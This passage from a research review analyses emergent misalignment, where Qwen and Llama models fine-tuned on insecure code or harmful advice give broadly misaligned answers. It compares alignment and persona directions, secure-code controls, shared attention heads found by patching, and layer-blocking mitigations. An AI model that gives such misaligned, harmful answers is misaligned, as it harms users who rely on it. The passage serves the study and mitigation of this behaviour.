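A third argument concerns the last layer, where Giordani used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the Instruct model differs from the base model. One direction for insecure code closely resembled the main direction for toxic answers. When refusals replaced the toxic answers, the similarity that had been strongest became the most negative, which Giordani interprets as a contrast between misaligned answers and refusals. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a strongly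 negative similarity indicates a shared axis just as a positive one does. That axis could represent something toxic answers and refusals have in common.

### A control trained on secure code

Giordani did not project a model fine-tuned on secure code. Drake and Eberstadt provide this control for the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the Instruct model on secure or insecure code, either with LoRA at rank 32 or by training all weights. They measured how the average hidden states in a band of late layers moved along two directions. The alignment direction again runs from the base model to the Instruct model. The persona direction is the average difference between hidden states on misaligned and aligned answers.

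| Training of the Instruct model | Shift along alignment direction | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −58.8 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| LoRA, secure code | −62.2 | 0.00 | 0.1% |
| All weights, insecure code | −123.1 | −0.10 | 0.3% |
| All weights, secure code | −117.2 | −0.05 | 0.2% |

In each row, the shifts come from one training run and the rates come from several. The secure-code rates are the insecure-code rates minus the differences the paper reports.

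Fine-tuning on secure code moved the model back toward the base model about as far as fine-tuning on insecure code did. Training all weights on insecure code moved it twice as far as LoRA did, yet produced almost no misaligned answers, so a fall along the alignment direction is not enough to make a model misaligned. The shifts from secure and insecure code were also similar at every depth, so the layer where the fall begins cannot be specific to misalignment. The model moved toward the persona direction only when it was trained on insecure code with LoRA, and mostly in the late layers.

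This last result is partly circular, because Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from models trained with LoRA on insecure code. In a separate test that supports the result, they added a persona direction from one model to the hidden states of another that had not been fine-tuned the same way. With this direction added, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions.

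When the base model was fine-tuned with LoRA, insecure code led to 1.4 percentage points more misaligned answers than secure code. Erosion cannot explain this increase, because the base model had no alignment training to lose. Its hidden states had moved slightly toward the Instruct model's, with a cosine of 0.24.

The control has an important weakness because Drake and Eberstadt trained on plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Training on either kind of code may therefore have made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant, which would exaggerate the shift seen with both. Giordani's model could have lost less of its chat style and more of something else. Repeating Giordani's projection on a Coder model trained on secure code in the usual chat format would show how much of the fall is specific to insecure code.

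Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, seems to find the opposite. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a direction at the last layer separated the insecure-code model's hidden states from the original model's with 99.6 percent accuracy. For the secure-code model, the accuracy was 50.0 percent and the effect size was 0.0. But any fixed shift, harmful or not, can separate two sets of states almost perfectly. The secure-code result is more surprising, because accuracy was exactly at chance after training on thousands of examples, which is what one would see if the secure-code adapter had not been active. The study also measured misalignment by how often code appeared in answers to non-coding questions, which is closer to a measure of style than of values.

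Other evidence suggests that more than style is involved. Nadaf looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the model on identical answers under system prompts describing the speaker as reckless or cautious, and computed the persona directions from the differences between the hidden states. About 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lay outside a subspace built the same way from style differences. Removing the persona directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

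Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, prompted the much larger Qwen3-235B to play various personas and measured how many dimensions the resulting hidden states covered. The misaligned version's hidden states covered fewer dimensions than those of either the original or a version trained on harmless data, most clearly in the final layers. The comparison with harmless fine-tuning makes it less likely that this late difference is just the usual effect of fine-tuning on the last layers.

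There is still some evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes existing alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more after this training, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper acknowledges that this may reflect general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Models with higher initial scores also have more room to fall.

### Attention heads shared by misaligned models

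Some researchers have looked for the components that carry misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used LoRA to fine-tune three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, but not on code. On 168 unrelated prompts, 27 to 35 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned. The paper calls the original Instruct model "Base", although it had already been through alignment training.

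For each fine-tuned model, Haseeb and Tahir estimated a misalignment direction v at every layer from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers. They then scanned all 36 layers on ten other prompts. At the last token of the prompt, they measured how much closer fine-tuning had moved the hidden state to this direction:

gap(l) = cos(h_tuned(l), v(l)) − cos(h_original(l), v(l))

Layers are numbered from 0.

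| Layer | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 22 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.061 |
| 23 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| 25 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| 27 | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.066 |

They chose layer 23, about two thirds of the way through the network, because the gap there was large in all three models and positive on every prompt. The gap was largest at that layer in the medical and finance models, while in the sports model the gap at layer 35 was larger by 0.0001. Adding the misalignment direction at layer 23 also increased misaligned answers, for example from 30 to 48 out of 80 in the sports model.

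To find the heads that contribute to the gap, the researchers ran the original model on a prompt and replaced one head's output at every prompt token with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. They then measured how far the hidden state at layer 23 moved toward the misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads below layer 23.

Heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18 were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were an independent random choice, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. But the lists were not fully independent, because all three models started from the same weights and the answer pairs that defined their directions all came from the medical model.

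Patching the top five heads from each fine-tuned model together into the original model reproduced about 22 percent of the gap for the medical model, 48 percent for finance and 52 percent for sports. Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the intervention, replacing these heads' outputs in the fine-tuned models with the original model's. They tested this on nine prompts with 16 answers each, and compared it with replacing random heads from the same layers.

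| Fine-tuned model | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between misaligned models. Taking their outputs from another misaligned model instead of the original one restored, on average, 59 to 119 percent of the heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

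Replacing the medical model's five heads hardly changed the same preference in a model trained on good medical advice. This suggests that the heads do not have the same effect after harmless training, but Haseeb and Tahir did not trace which heads matter most in the model trained on good advice. The effect sizes are also uncertain because they used only nine prompts and one training run per dataset.

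### Why a traceable layer may not be the origin

Haseeb and Tahir say that the misalignment direction can be traced at layer 23, but that their choice of this layer does not identify where misalignment first arises. The same is true of Giordani's layer 30 and any other layer a scan selects, because the hidden state at one layer contains the results of all earlier layers.

A change may not show up in a scan at the layer where it begins. Suppose the alignment direction is the first coordinate and the Instruct state at layer 10 is (1, 0), which scores 1. Fine-tuning changes layer 10 so that it outputs (1, 0.5), which also scores 1. Layer 11 has the same weights in both models and subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The Instruct state stays at (1, 0), but the fine-tuned state becomes (0.5, 0.5). The fine-tuned model's score therefore falls from 1 to 0.5 at layer 11, although the change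 began at layer 10.

As with weight patching, Haseeb and Tahir's search could find only components below the layer they traced from. All the heads in their top-five lists are in layers 17 to 22. Tracing from layer 35 would have included twelve more layers and might have given different lists.

Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches also capture differences in what a head receives from earlier layers, so a head that passes all the tests may still have unchanged weights. Weight patching would avoid this problem.

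A scan at one token can miss changes that begin at another. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had an original model write answers while attending to keys and values that a fine-tuned model had computed for the preceding tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B and harmful medical advice, this made 4.8 percent of the original model's answers misaligned, compared with 7.2 percent for the fine-tuned model and none for the unpatched original. Across the misalignment tasks, much of the effect came from a few positions, including the last prompt token. For the finance and sports models, predictions began to shift even when only tokens in the system prompt, which comes before the user's question, were patched. A scan at the last prompt token may therefore detect a change only after attention has carried it there.

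The loss of alignment may also not originate in a single layer. LoRA changed weights throughout the network in Haseeb and Tahir's models, so several layers could have contributed from the start of training. Switching off the updates in one block at a time, as Chen and colleagues did for preference training, would test this.

Even if a change can be traced to a layer, that layer isn't necessarily the best place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this for stored facts and found that, after controlling for which layer was edited, the strength of the traced effect explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success.

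Blocking misalignment at one layer can work well at first. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised increases in selected misalignment features at the 20th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment by 93 percent on average across six training domains. Misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for much longer, and the evidence suggested it then depended on other features or layers.
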